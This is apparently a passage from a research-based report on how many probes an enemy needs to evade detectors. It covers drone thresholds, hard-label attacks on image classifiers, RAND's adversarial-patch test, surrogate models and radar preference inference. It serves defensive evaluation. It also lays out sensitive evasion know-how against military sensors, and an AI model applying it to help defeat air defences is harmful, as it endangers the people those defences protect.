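Most detectors use more than one measurement. If a system reacts only to drones that are both large enough and fast enough, the enemy can find the size threshold with fast drones and then the speed threshold with large ones. If each range has 40 steps, finding two thresholds takes 12 clean probes and finding three takes 18. A limit on losses matters more when there are two thresholds, because the enemy can't find both with a single loss. *Egg Drop Problems* (Cao, Chen and Miller, 2026) makes this point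 about a two-dimensional version of the puzzle. With two losses, the enemy can find both thresholds by going up each range one step at a time, which takes up to 78 probes.

A change in one measurement may also offset a change in another. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and reacts if the total exceeds a threshold, so a small, fast drone may score the same as a larger, slower one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to evade such a classifier with little change to an ideal input, which here would be the drone the enemy would most like to send. Each change carries a penalty proportional to its size. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it does not.

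The attacker turns the flagged input into the unflagged one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. From a point near the boundary, it then measures how far each other feature must move to flip the label, which gives the relative weights. For continuous measurements, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can come within any chosen percentage of the smallest sacrifice needed to evade detection, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The change that requires the least sacrifice involves a single feature. If slowing down lowers the score more than shrinking does for the same sacrifice, the enemy gains nothing by shrinking the drone. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, the guarantee is weaker. If every change requires the same sacrifice, the attacker can be sure of needing at most twice the minimum number of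 changes.

A polynomial number of queries can still be far too many for an enemy with drones. Lowd and Meek tried the yes-or-no version on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 messages. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words, and the longest took about 6.5 million. But the filters had almost 290,000 features, while a simple radar detector has only a handful, and Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

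*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers with curved boundaries, provided that either the detected or the undetected region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose the detected region is convex and costs add up across the quantities, as in Lowd and Meek's work. The attacker picks a total cost and spends all of it on one quantity at a time, once upwards and once downwards, which takes 2D probes for D quantities. If the detector reacts to all of them, convexity guarantees that it also reacts to every lower-cost change. If it misses one, the attacker has found a way through at that cost. Either way, the attacker can halve the range of costs and repeat.

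With three quantities and six halvings, this takes at most 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 probes. A refined method needs fewer probes when the search takes many halvings. Its probe count grows in proportion to L + √L·D, where L is the number of halvings and D is the number of quantities. No method can guarantee success with fewer probes than the larger of D and L, which is six here.

The count grows faster in the other cases that Nelson and colleagues studied. If the undetected region is convex, as with a detector that raises an alarm at anything outside a normal envelope, their method takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling D, the number of quantities, therefore multiplies the count by about 32. If the detected region is convex and the attacker wants the undetected input with the smallest straight-line distance from the ideal one, the worst case grows exponentially with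 D for every possible method. This protects only systems with many measurements, because the proven minimum for coming within 10% of the smallest distance is 3 queries for three quantities and about seven million for twenty.

### Interactions and gaps

Searching a linear or convex boundary takes few probes because the enemy can infer from each reaction how the system will respond to many other inputs. Interactions between quantities weaken that inference. If the speed threshold changes irregularly with the drone's size, the enemy can't reuse a result from one size at another, and a six-probe search at each of 40 sizes takes 240 probes. If larger drones are never harder to detect, the enemy can follow the boundary step by step in about 80 probes. An enemy that needs only one combination of size and speed that avoids detection may stop much sooner.

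A gap inside the detected region can take the most probes to find. Suppose the detector reacts everywhere in the 40 dB range except in a single 1 dB step. The enemy can't tell from a reaction which direction the gap is in, so halving the range doesn't work, and the enemy may have to make 39 probes that all draw a reaction. With three such quantities, there are 64,000 combinations to try. Lowd and Meek give the extreme case of a classifier that lets only two inputs through. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or brute force.

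Testers have the same difficulty. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner studied outside examiners who try to certify a classifier by querying it (*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). If the classifier treats one point differently from all others, no finite set of queries is guaranteed to find that point.

How quickly an enemy finds a gun's blind spot depends on its location as well as its size. An enemy can find a blind spot at the edge of the range of possible flights, such as low, slow flight, by flying lower and slower until the firing stops. A blind spot in the middle of the range that covered 1% of possible flights would take 100 random flights to find on average, and the gun would fire at 99 of them.

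### Why field counts run higher

All these counts assume that the detector stays the same during the search. Nelson and colleagues assume a fixed classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. They acknowledge that real attackers may see only some of the classifier's reactions and may be unable to produce every input they want to try. Lowd and Meek left noisy and changing classifiers as open questions.

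In the field, thresholds drift as the weather changes or technicians adjust the equipment. Suppose a probe at 20 dB draws no reaction while the threshold is at 21 dB, and overnight the threshold falls to 17 dB. An enemy using a plain halving search has ruled out everything below 20 dB, so it probes only above that level. Every later probe draws a reaction, so the enemy concludes that the threshold lies between 20 and 21 dB and sends its raid at 19 dB, where the detector now reacts. The enemy can avoid this by repeating old probes, which raises the count. It can also send drones that look several decibels smaller than the threshold it found, which requires no extra probes, but such drones may be hard to build.

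Crew changes also blur the result. If one crew fires at drones above 15 dB and another only above 22 dB, and the enemy doesn't know who is on duty, probes between those values draw fire about half the time. Finding both thresholds takes two searches and some way to tell the crews apart. An enemy that only wants to get past either crew can look for the level below which neither fires.

An enemy needs five searches, or 30 clean probes, to find every threshold among five batteries with unrelated settings. If its route passes all five, it needs only the lowest threshold, and it can treat a reaction from any battery as a reaction from the group. If the batteries share software and settings, the enemy can spread six probes among them and use the resulting threshold against all five.

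### What to record for a real system

The evaluator can estimate the count from a few facts about the system. When a fact is uncertain, it is safer to plan with the assumption that gives the lower count.

- **Quantities and ranges.** Which measurements affect the reaction, how much the enemy already knows about each threshold, and how precisely it needs to know it.
- **Reliability of each reaction.** The error rates from the inventory of reactions, and whether the timing of a reaction reveals more than a yes or a no.
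- **Losses.** What share of detected probes the enemy loses, and how many it could replace during the search.
- **Shape of the boundary.** Whether the thresholds are independent or trade off against each other, and whether tests have found any gaps inside the detected region.
- **Stability.** How long the software, settings and crews stay the same, and how many batteries share them.

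## Counting the probes needed to fool a recognition model

In the laboratory, researchers have fooled models that recognise objects in camera images with a few hundred queries, and by 2026 they often needed fewer than 50. They need so few because many different changes to an image will fool the model while staying within a set limit, and any one of them will do. Finding the smallest such change could take an astronomical number of queries, because the model works from one number for each colour of each pixel, or about 150,000 numbers for a photograph 224 pixels square.

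### How a hard-label search works

Most hard-label searches start, as the Boundary Attack does, from a version of the image altered so heavily that the model gets it wrong. The attacker then repeatedly halves the gap between that version and the original to find how far away the decision boundary is in that direction. Finding it to within a thousandth of the original gap takes ten queries.

The attacker then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer. It changes the original by the same amount in a slightly different direction and submits the result. If the model still gets it wrong, the boundary is no farther away in the new direction, so the attacker measures the distance again and continues from there. Otherwise it tries another direction. The search ends when the change is small enough or the attacker runs out of queries.

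Methods differ mainly in how they choose the next direction. The Boundary Attack of 2017 chooses it at random. Some later methods test many small variations and combine the answers to estimate where the boundary is closest. RayS, from 2020, makes every colour value either brighter or darker by the same amount, and switches whole blocks of pixels from one to the other. This crude method can work because the attacker doesn't have to be right about most of the image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when they chose correctly between brighter and darker for just the 20 to 30% of values that mattered most.

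Researchers limit the size of the change in two ways. Some cap the change to any single colour value, for example at 5% of the range from darkest to brightest. Others cap the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which allows a large change to a few values if the rest hardly change.

### Query counts from 2017 to 2026

According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find small image changes that fool a model. They compared it with later methods on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. They also counted flagged queries, which the model assigned to the class the attacker wanted to escape. In the field, a flagged query corresponds to a probe that the defence detects or engages.

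| Method | Limit on the change | Median queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Straight-line distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Straight-line distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Straight-line distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Straight-line distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 3% for any one value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
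| RayS | 3% for any one value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

A straight-line distance of 10 is the same as changing every colour value by about 2.6% of its range. The Boundary Attack's count is far below 100,000 here, presumably because this limit is looser and the median leaves out the hardest images.

Newer methods need fewer queries. Liu and colleagues ran tests on ResNet-50 in which each pixel value could change by at most 5%. RayS fooled the model on 16.5% of images within 50 queries and on 51% within 200 queries. Their own method reached 55% within 50 queries, though they used 200 images, so that figure could be off by about seven points either way. A version with one setting fixed in advance succeeded on a fifth of the images within five queries, but finding that setting takes earlier work on the model.

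They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. With the same 5% cap, they succeeded on 75–100% of images, and the median successful attack took 21–23 queries. Doubling the cap to 10% raised the success rates to 97–100% and reduced the medians to 15–17 queries.

An attacker may also want the model to give one particular wrong label, not just any wrong label. The September 2026 paper *GuidedRay* compares the two aims on DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier. Forcing a chosen label succeeded much less often, even though the attacker could change each value by almost seven times as much. Making a drone pass for a particular friendly aircraft is therefore harder than keeping it from being labelled "drone". If a classifier has only two labels, the aims are the same.

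| Work | Model | Aim | Allowed change | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 5% for any one value | 50 | 55.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 5% for any one value | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP, a large model that learns from captioned images | Any wrong label | 5% for any one value | 50 | 39.5% |
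| Liu and colleagues | CLIP | Any wrong label | 5% for any one value | 1,000 | 78.5% |
| *GuidedRay* | DenseNet-121 | Any wrong label | 3% for any one value | 1,000 | 67.6% |
| *GuidedRay* | DenseNet-121 | One chosen label | 20% for any one value | 1,000 | 24.6% |

Defenders can raise the number of queries an attacker needs by training the model on altered images, a method called adversarial training. On a small image classifier with a 3% cap, *GuidedRay* forced a chosen label on 81% of images within 5,000 queries, but only 5.7% after adversarial training. The protection is weaker when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Liu and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model on about half of the images within 1,000 queries.

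### What flagged queries cost

An enemy that uses up a drone on each probe cares about how many queries are flagged as well as how many it makes. Debenedetti and colleagues assign every query a base penalty and every flagged query an additional, much higher one. Under those penalties, the egg-dropping search with one loss allowed does better than halving, because it measures the distance to the boundary with a single flagged query.

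"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" presents versions of several attacks redesigned to make fewer flagged queries, with reductions by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3. The largest reduction was for OPT, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686. The version of HopSkipJump with the fewest flagged queries cut them by a factor of less than two but made at least 350 times as many queries in total, which on ImageNet means more than 600,000. By the paper's estimate, this trade makes sense only if a flagged query does the attacker about 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Few drone units face a ratio that high, since even a drone that comes back has taken up a crew, a battery and part of a night.

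The trade-off was better with RayS. Its stealthier version made 103 to 181 flagged queries on three image tasks, less than half as many as the original, and at most 3.4 times as many queries in total. On those figures, an enemy should prefer the stealthier version if a lost drone costs at least about six times as much as a flight.

A commercial detector of explicit images was harder to fool than the laboratory models. RayS needed 172 flagged queries, and its stealthier version 79, to reduce the median change in any one value to 12.5% of its range, which is still visible. The researchers attributed the difficulty to ordinary image files, which store each colour as one of 256 levels and so prevent the very fine adjustments that the search relies on. Someone altering a real drone with paint and tape has even less precise control.

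*A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026) balances the two kinds of query instead of only avoiding the high-cost kind. Its search is more cautious than halving and favours directions likely to draw a low-cost answer. On standard image benchmarks it had a lower total cost than earlier methods, and in some settings it produced changes up to 40% smaller. That figure is for the size of the change, so it doesn't convert directly into flights saved.

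### A minimum that no attacker can beat

Better methods keep lowering the number of probes needed, so Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a minimum that applies to every method. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows both the task and the training procedure. It doesn't know which examples the defender trained on, so it can't tell which of many possible boundaries the training produced. It succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker who knew the boundary exactly would.

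Their proof rests on counting plans, where a plan specifies how to alter every possible input. Suppose the best single plan would succeed against a share P of the boundaries that training could have produced. An attacker that makes q queries receives one of at most 2^q patterns of yes-or-no answers, so it can choose among at most 2^q plans. Together those plans succeed against at most a share 2^q × P of the boundaries. To succeed with probability S, the attacker therefore needs

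q ≥ log₂(S / P)

If the best plan works against one boundary in 1,000, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 10 queries. If it works against one in a million, the minimum is 20. More varied boundaries make P smaller, which raises the minimum, but only slowly. For the formula's minimum to reach 100 queries, P would have to be about one in 10³⁰.

P is hard to calculate for a real training procedure, so Głuch and Urbanke work with two toy tasks. In one, the examples lie along two parallel lines, one for each label, and the model gives a new point the label of the nearest training example. They proved that if the lines are not too close together and the attacker can move a point by up to a tenth of the distance between them, the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary between the labels depends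 only on the examples near it, so an attacker that has learned one stretch knows little about the rest. Głuch and Urbanke expect that if the defender separated the same examples with a straight line, two halving searches would be enough, however many examples there were.

The other task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, using a small neural network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. For a constant error rate, such as 1%, the researchers proved that the minimum number of probes is proportional to d, but only for a simplified case in which the errors form a single cap placed at random on one of the spheres. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

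They also proved that the minimum number of queries depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs, no input is more error-prone than another across training runs, and a fully informed attacker could raise the error rate to η. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η / 3δ) queries. For a detector that misses 5% of ordinary drones and that a fully informed enemy could fool every time, the minimum is three queries. To guarantee a minimum of 20, the detector would have to miss no more than about one ordinary drone in three million. At the reliability levels that weapons testers usually deal with, the theorem guarantees only a few queries, although the true number needed may be much higher.

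### From laboratory queries to field probes

In the laboratory, 50 queries means 50 image files, and the attacker can change any pixel, including the sky behind the drone. In the field, the attacker can change only the drone and has to paint or build each new version. The changes may also be too small to show up reliably in the image the model receives, since a passing cloud can alter the brightness of a surface by far more than 5%.

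Routine image processing can erase the changes that fool a recognition model. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with images of cats altered so that a classifier labelled them "dog", with no pixel value changed by more than 10%. The images were then saved as JPEGs, a common format that discards fine detail. Across four attack methods, only 1.3% to 18.7% of the images, depending on the method, lost less than 0.05 of the model's confidence in "dog". The paper's own method, which smooths the changes, held up better than that range suggests, since 89% of its images lost less than 0.3. All four methods needed the model's confidence scores, which an enemy watching a gun would not have.

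Misread reactions and losses raise the count further. Suppose the notional battery guarding the power station used a camera model, and an enemy needed 50 correct answers. If the enemy listened for the tracking radar, it would read each reaction correctly about 95% of the time or slightly more. To be 95% sure of all 50 answers, it could fly each version five times and go with the majority reading, which would take 250 flights. If the battery recognised the drone on half of those flights, the enemy would lose about 59 drones at the earlier loss rate of 76 in 160. An enemy that misread one reaction in five would need 21 flights for each version, or 1,050 in all, and would lose about 250 drones.

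A search can still succeed after a few wrong answers, so these totals may be too high. But a laboratory attack only has to fool the model on a single photograph, while a drone's appearance changes with its angle, its distance and the light. If a paint scheme had to work from ten angles and the enemy tested each one, the enemy would need 2,500 flights instead of 250. Even then, the search might fail, as it did for 45% of the laboratory images.

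However, researchers cap the change so that a person would notice little or nothing, while an enemy can make a drone look as strange as it likes, provided the drone still flies and carries its load. The commercial services became easier to fool when researchers doubled the cap, so an enemy free to change a drone's outline, colour and flight path might need far fewer versions than the laboratory counts imply.

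A gun's camera also has to find the drone in a wider scene before labeling it. Liu and colleagues tried their attack on a detector that does both, Faster R-CNN, using everyday photographs. Within 50 queries, the best version of their attack succeeded on 43.5% of images, compared with 17% for the strongest earlier method. Like their other tests and those in *GuidedRay*, this one used altered image files, not a printed or painted object in front of a camera.

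### RAND's model and its Jeep

An attacker can avoid probing the target by building a surrogate model. In 2022 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation whose clients include the Pentagon, published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues of how well this method works and whether the resulting attacks work outdoors. In its scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, and the enemy wants the software to overlook it.

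They first trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and it correctly labelled 73% of unaltered test pictures. They then attacked it at five levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker could always alter any pixel. At every level except full knowledge, the attacker worked from a surrogate model and did not query the target.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
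|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| Every parameter of the model | 8% |

Keeping the model secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the attacker trained its surrogate on blurred pictures, to imitate a different camera, the model's accuracy under attack was 20% instead of 18%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate may have worked so well because CIFAR-10 pictures are very alike, so any two models trained on them are similar. An enemy building a surrogate for a military sensor may not have data that match so closely.

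One defence against theft, called shelved models, is to split the training data, train a separate model on each part, and field one of them. If an enemy steals the fielded model, the defender replaces it with one held in reserve. But each model is weaker because it is trained on less data. In tests, three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept 10 to 12% accuracy against an attacker with no inside knowledge, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. The single model kept 8% once stolen, so shelving raises accuracy by two to four percentage points if there is a theft and lowers it by six to eight if there isn't. On these figures, it improves expected accuracy only if the chance of theft is above about 60 to 80%.

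For the outdoor test, they drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed printed patches, brightly patterned sheets meant to confuse a detector, with complete knowledge of the three detection models under attack. When they added the patches digitally to images, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three. The printed patches on the real Jeep did much less. From about 100 feet, two of the models still detected the Jeep, but as two separate objects. Above that height the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

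The models were not ideal for the test. None had a category for Jeeps, two were trained on satellite pictures of towns, and one of those two often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The 100-foot figure also depends on the camera and the patch size, since a longer lens would show the pattern from farther away. Zhang and colleagues still expect that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

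They add that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would let the model identify a vehicle every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. But successive frames look almost the same, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between identifications could be much longer.

Simpler tricks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, or better. A system that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. An adversarial attack that added inaudible noise reduced this to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. In a simulation of radar images, placing metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32, but retraining the detector brought the score back to 56. Reflectors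 also show up as bright spots, which may prompt someone to look closer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies, because such attacks are hard to design and deploy, and cheaper concealment often works better. They also expect a defender to correct a known weakness quickly. They estimate that developing a software patch or new tactics takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours and training people takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, which depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. This may be the longest part of the update time (the time from the enemy's first use of a learned weakness to a working correction in the field), because a missed drone raises no alarm.

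### Moving the search off the battlefield

The cost of flying probes protects a defender only until the enemy captures a unit and can run its queries on that instead. At ten queries a second, the 100,000 queries of the original Boundary Attack would take less than three hours. The enemy could also fly painted drones past the captured camera at realistic distances to find out which changes still fool the model in real light and optics. It would then need battlefield probes only to confirm that fielded units still behave like the captured one. If it also recovered the training data, it might not need to query anything. Głuch and Urbanke point out that an attacker who knows the training examples and procedure can compute the model, provided the procedure has no random element.

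Research since the RAND study supports part of this argument. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attacked a CLIP model with and without surrogates, two ordinary image classifiers used to choose promising directions for changing the image. They allowed an average change of about 3% per colour value.

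| Surrogates | Success within 2,000 queries | Success within 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| One (ResNet-50) | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| One (ConViT) | 43.3% | 69.1% |
| Two | 48.7% | 78.8% |

The attacker did better with two surrogate models and 2,000 queries than with no surrogates and 10,000 queries. Neither surrogate was a copy of the target, so an enemy might get a similar benefit by retraining a commercial model on pictures of its own drones, which it can photograph as often as it wants and from every angle.

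Surrogates don't always help this much. When Xu and colleagues tried to make a different model, Swin Transformer, output one chosen label, two surrogates made almost no difference after 20,000 queries. Liu and colleagues warn that attacks using surrogates become much less effective when the surrogate's design differs greatly from the target's, or when the two were trained on different kinds of image. A surrogate trained on daylight photographs may be little help against a model that uses a thermal camera.

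All these attacks since 2022 altered image files, so they show that the search now takes fewer queries but do not overturn RAND's outdoor result. The patches on the Jeep failed even though their designers knew everything about the models, and capturing a unit would not have given the camera any more pixels. A captured unit would, however, have let an enemy try hundreds of other patterns, shapes and flight paths at the distances that matter, which RAND did not do. The evaluator therefore needs to know both how many queries it takes to find a disguise and the distance at which that disguise stops working. If the gun normally opens fire at 500 metres, a pattern that the camera can make out only within 30 metres comes too late to save the drone.

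## Inferring how an adaptive radar allocates its effort

An enemy that probes a recognition model usually gets one label back for each probe. An adaptive radar changes its waveform, beam or dwell time (how long the beam stays on one object) in response to its target, and an observer can learn more from each change than a yes or no. The radar has limited time and power, so effort spent on one drone or measurement leaves less for the rest. The inventory of reactions recorded only whether the tracking radar was on or off. An observer who also records how the radar divides its effort may be able to work out what its software ranks highest, and so what it will neglect in the next raid.

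*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for how several kinds of pulse affect a radar's accuracy. If a radar doubles the length of a triangular pulse and the signal strength stays the same, its typical error in distance doubles and its typical error in speed halves. A radar that lengthens its pulses when a drone starts to weave therefore gives up accuracy in distance to measure speed better.

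### Manoeuvres as prices

The method comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference. An economist who knows what a shopper bought, and at what prices, can test whether the purchases fit any consistent set of preferences. In the radar version, the drone's manoeuvres act as the prices and the radar's settings as the purchases. A utility replaces the shopper's preferences. It is a formula that scores every possible combination of settings and gives a higher score when any quantity increases. The observer doesn't know the formula, but tests whether one exists under which every response was the highest-scoring combination available to the radar given the drone's manoeuvres.

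Krishnamurthy and colleagues apply this to two decisions. In the first, the radar divides its time among several of the observer's drones, each carrying a receiver that estimates how much of that time the drone gets. The price of time on a drone is the precision with which the radar's tracker already predicts its motion, so time on a drone that flies steadily has a higher price than time on one that weaves. In the second, the radar adjusts its waveform to follow a single drone. The prices depend on how strongly the drone manoeuvres in each component of its motion, and the purchases are the precision of the radar's measurements of each component. A budget limits the total, because greater precision makes the radar easier to detect or leaves less effort for other targets.

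A probe in this model is a period of manoeuvring long enough for the tracker's error to settle. If that took ten seconds, a drone that wasn't shot down could make 50 probes in just over eight minutes of a single flight. The probe budget may therefore matter less here than for an enemy that has to build or repaint a drone for each probe.

### Afriat's theorem

Let αₖ be the k-th probe and βₖ the radar's response to it. Each is a list of m numbers, where m is at least two: αₖ(i) is the price of quantity i, and βₖ(i) is the amount of it that the radar chose. The cost of any response β at the prices of probe k is

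αₖ′β = αₖ(1)β(1) + … + αₖ(m)β(m)

and the budget requires αₖ′β ≤ 1. The radar maximises a utility U if, at every probe, βₖ has the highest score U(β) of all the responses within the budget.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an observer can test for this without guessing the formula. If response B was within the radar's budget when it chose response A, then A must score at least as high as B, and strictly higher if B would have left some of the budget unused. By Afriat's theorem, some utility explains the whole record if and only if no chain of these comparisons leads back to its starting point with a strict preference along the way.

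Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, a monograph on the subject, gives the equivalent test in inequalities. With N probes, a utility exists if and only if there are numbers φ₁ to φ_N, and positive numbers λ₁ to λ_N, such that

φₛ − φₖ − λₖ αₖ′(βₛ − βₖ) ≤ 0

for every k and s from 1 to N. Here φₖ stands for the score of response k, and λₖ for the extra score that a little more budget would have bought at probe k. The inequality limits how far response s can outscore response k: by no more than its extra cost at probe k, multiplied by λₖ. Fifty probes give 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, which ordinary linear-programming software can check.

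Two probes are enough to show how the test works. Suppose the first probe sets the weights α₁ = (0.5, 1) and the second sets α₂ = (1, 0.5). The radar responds with β₁ = (1, 0.5) and then β₂ = (0.5, 1), choosing more of whichever quantity has the lower weight. Each response has a weighted total of exactly 1 under its own probe. Under the other probe its total would be 1.25, which exceeds the radar's limit of 1. The radar therefore never chose one response when the other was available, so its choices reveal no preference between the two and cannot contradict each other. Setting φ₁ = φ₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 makes the left side of both inequalities −0.25. One utility that produces exactly these responses is the product β(1) × β(2).

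Now suppose the radar responds with (0, 1) and then (1, 0), each time spending its whole budget on the higher-priced quantity. Each response again costs 1 at its own probe's prices but 0.5 at the other probe's. At the first probe, the radar chose (0, 1) when (1, 0) would have left half the budget unspent, so (0, 1) must score higher. Its choice at the second probe implies the opposite. The inequalities become φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 0.5λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 0.5λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

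A radar can also pass such a short test by chance. If it split its budget at random at each of these two probes, with every split equally likely, its choices would contradict each other only one time in nine. More probes make a chance pass less likely because each new one is compared with all the earlier ones, and 50 probes give 1,225 pairs.

### Many utilities fit the same record

Even a perfect record does not identify a single utility. Doubling every score, or squaring positive scores, leaves their order unchanged, so the observer can't infer the scale from the radar's choices. Utilities that rank responses differently can also fit every response so far but predict different responses to the next probe. The observer is left with a set of possible utilities, and its prediction for a new probe is the set of responses consistent with the record.

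In the consistent example, suppose the observer makes a third probe that weights both quantities by 2/3 in the radar's budget. The budget then allows a total of 1.5 units, split in any way, including either of the radar's earlier responses, (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1). If the radar chose more than one unit of the first quantity, it would contradict its choice at probe 1, and if it chose more than one unit of the second, it would contradict its choice at probe 2. The first quantity must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, which is a third of the 0 to 1.5 range that the budget alone allows. Under the product utility it would be 0.75, but so far the observer has no reason to prefer that utility to the others in the set.

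### Results in simulation

The evidence that an observer can do this comes from simulations of both the drone and the radar. In their simplest experiments, Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent a simulated radar 50 random probes, each with two prices, and the observer measured every response without error. Radars with three different utilities all passed Afriat's test, as the theorem guarantees, and the recovered utilities reflected how each radar behaved. For example, a radar whose utility was the sum of the two quantities put nearly everything into the one with the lower price, and the recovered utility was also a simple sum. Radars that responded at random failed the test with high probability.

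With noisy readings, even a perfectly consistent radar would usually break some of the inequalities. The observer therefore finds the smallest allowance that would make them solvable and compares it with the allowance that noise alone might require. The observer can still wrongly reject a radar that maximises a utility, though the researchers capped the chance of this at 5%. The observer can also wrongly accept a radar that responds at random, and no such cap applies to that error.

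In the noisy experiment, the radar divided its time among three drones over 20 probes. Readings of these time shares had a standard deviation of 0.1, or ten percentage points. With randomly chosen manoeuvres, the observer accepted essentially every random radar, so the test was useless. The researchers adjusted the manoeuvres over 200 rounds to make the two kinds of radar easier to tell apart, and the error fell to about 20%.

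Each of those 200 rounds needed at least two estimates of the error rate, and each estimate used 100 trials of 20 probes, for a total of at least 800,000 simulated probes. No enemy could fly that many. An enemy could run the rounds beforehand on a computer and fly only the final 20 probes, but it would then depend on its own model of how a radar without a consistent goal behaves.

This experiment lets the observer conclude, with some chance of error, that the radar follows a consistent goal. To exploit the radar, the observer would also have to predict where it will direct its effort next, but none of the paper's experiments tests a prediction against the radar's response to a new probe.

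### What the observer has to know already

The test requires the radar's full response, some of which may be impossible to observe from outside. A drone's receiver can time how long a beam stays on it. But the precision of the radar's measurements also depends on the strength of the echo relative to the noise inside the radar's receiver, which the drone can't measure. Poteat's team had the same problem with Soviet radars. Inferences about beam time are therefore likely to be easier in the field than inferences about waveforms.

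The observer must also know what the radar treats as a price. If the observer in the worked example mistakenly swapped the two prices at each probe, the consistent responses would look contradictory and the contradictory ones would look consistent. This mistake is plausible because Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two accounts of waveform choice with nearly opposite meanings, and an outsider can't see which one the radar's designers had in mind. In one, the radar seeks the most precise measurements within a cap. In the other, it seeks the least effort that keeps the tracking error below a limit, and strong manoeuvres lower the prices instead of raising them.

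The radar's goals may also change during the probing. A radar that valued only the second quantity at probe 1 and only the first at probe 2 would respond with the contradictory pair, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The observer would conclude that the radar had no consistent goal, when in fact it had switched from one goal to another. A crew that switches modes when a cruise missile appears would have this effect. The Krishnamurthy monograph describes measures for records that nearly pass, such as the largest share of the probes that some utility can explain, which would help if a few responses did not fit. Its final chapter covers goals that drift, but it assumes that the observer sees noisy versions of the gradients that the radar's software uses to improve its strategy, which is far more than a receiver on a drone would pick up.

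### Estimating where the radar thinks the drone is

A related method, inverse filtering, infers the tracker's estimate of the target's position instead of the tracker's goals. Many radars track with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts where the target will be, takes a measurement and moves its estimate part of the way towards that measurement. The fraction it moves is called the gain. A drone's operators can work out the gain from how the radar's beam lags, and this tells them something about the radar's accuracy. If the drone jumps 100 metres sideways and the beam follows by 60 metres at the next update and by 84 metres in total after two, the gain is 0.6. For a simple tracker that follows only position, this implies that the variance of the measurement error is about 1.1 times the variance assumed in the tracker for the target's movement between updates, since (1 − 0.6)/0.6² is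 about 1.1.

*Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) shows how to do this when the observer's readings are noisy too. The observer knows the drone's true position, records the radar's actions, and runs a second Kalman filter to track the estimate made by the radar's own filter. Each update takes about as much computation as ordinary tracking. The method assumes that the observer has a good model of the radar's tracker and of how the tracker's estimate determines the radar's actions.

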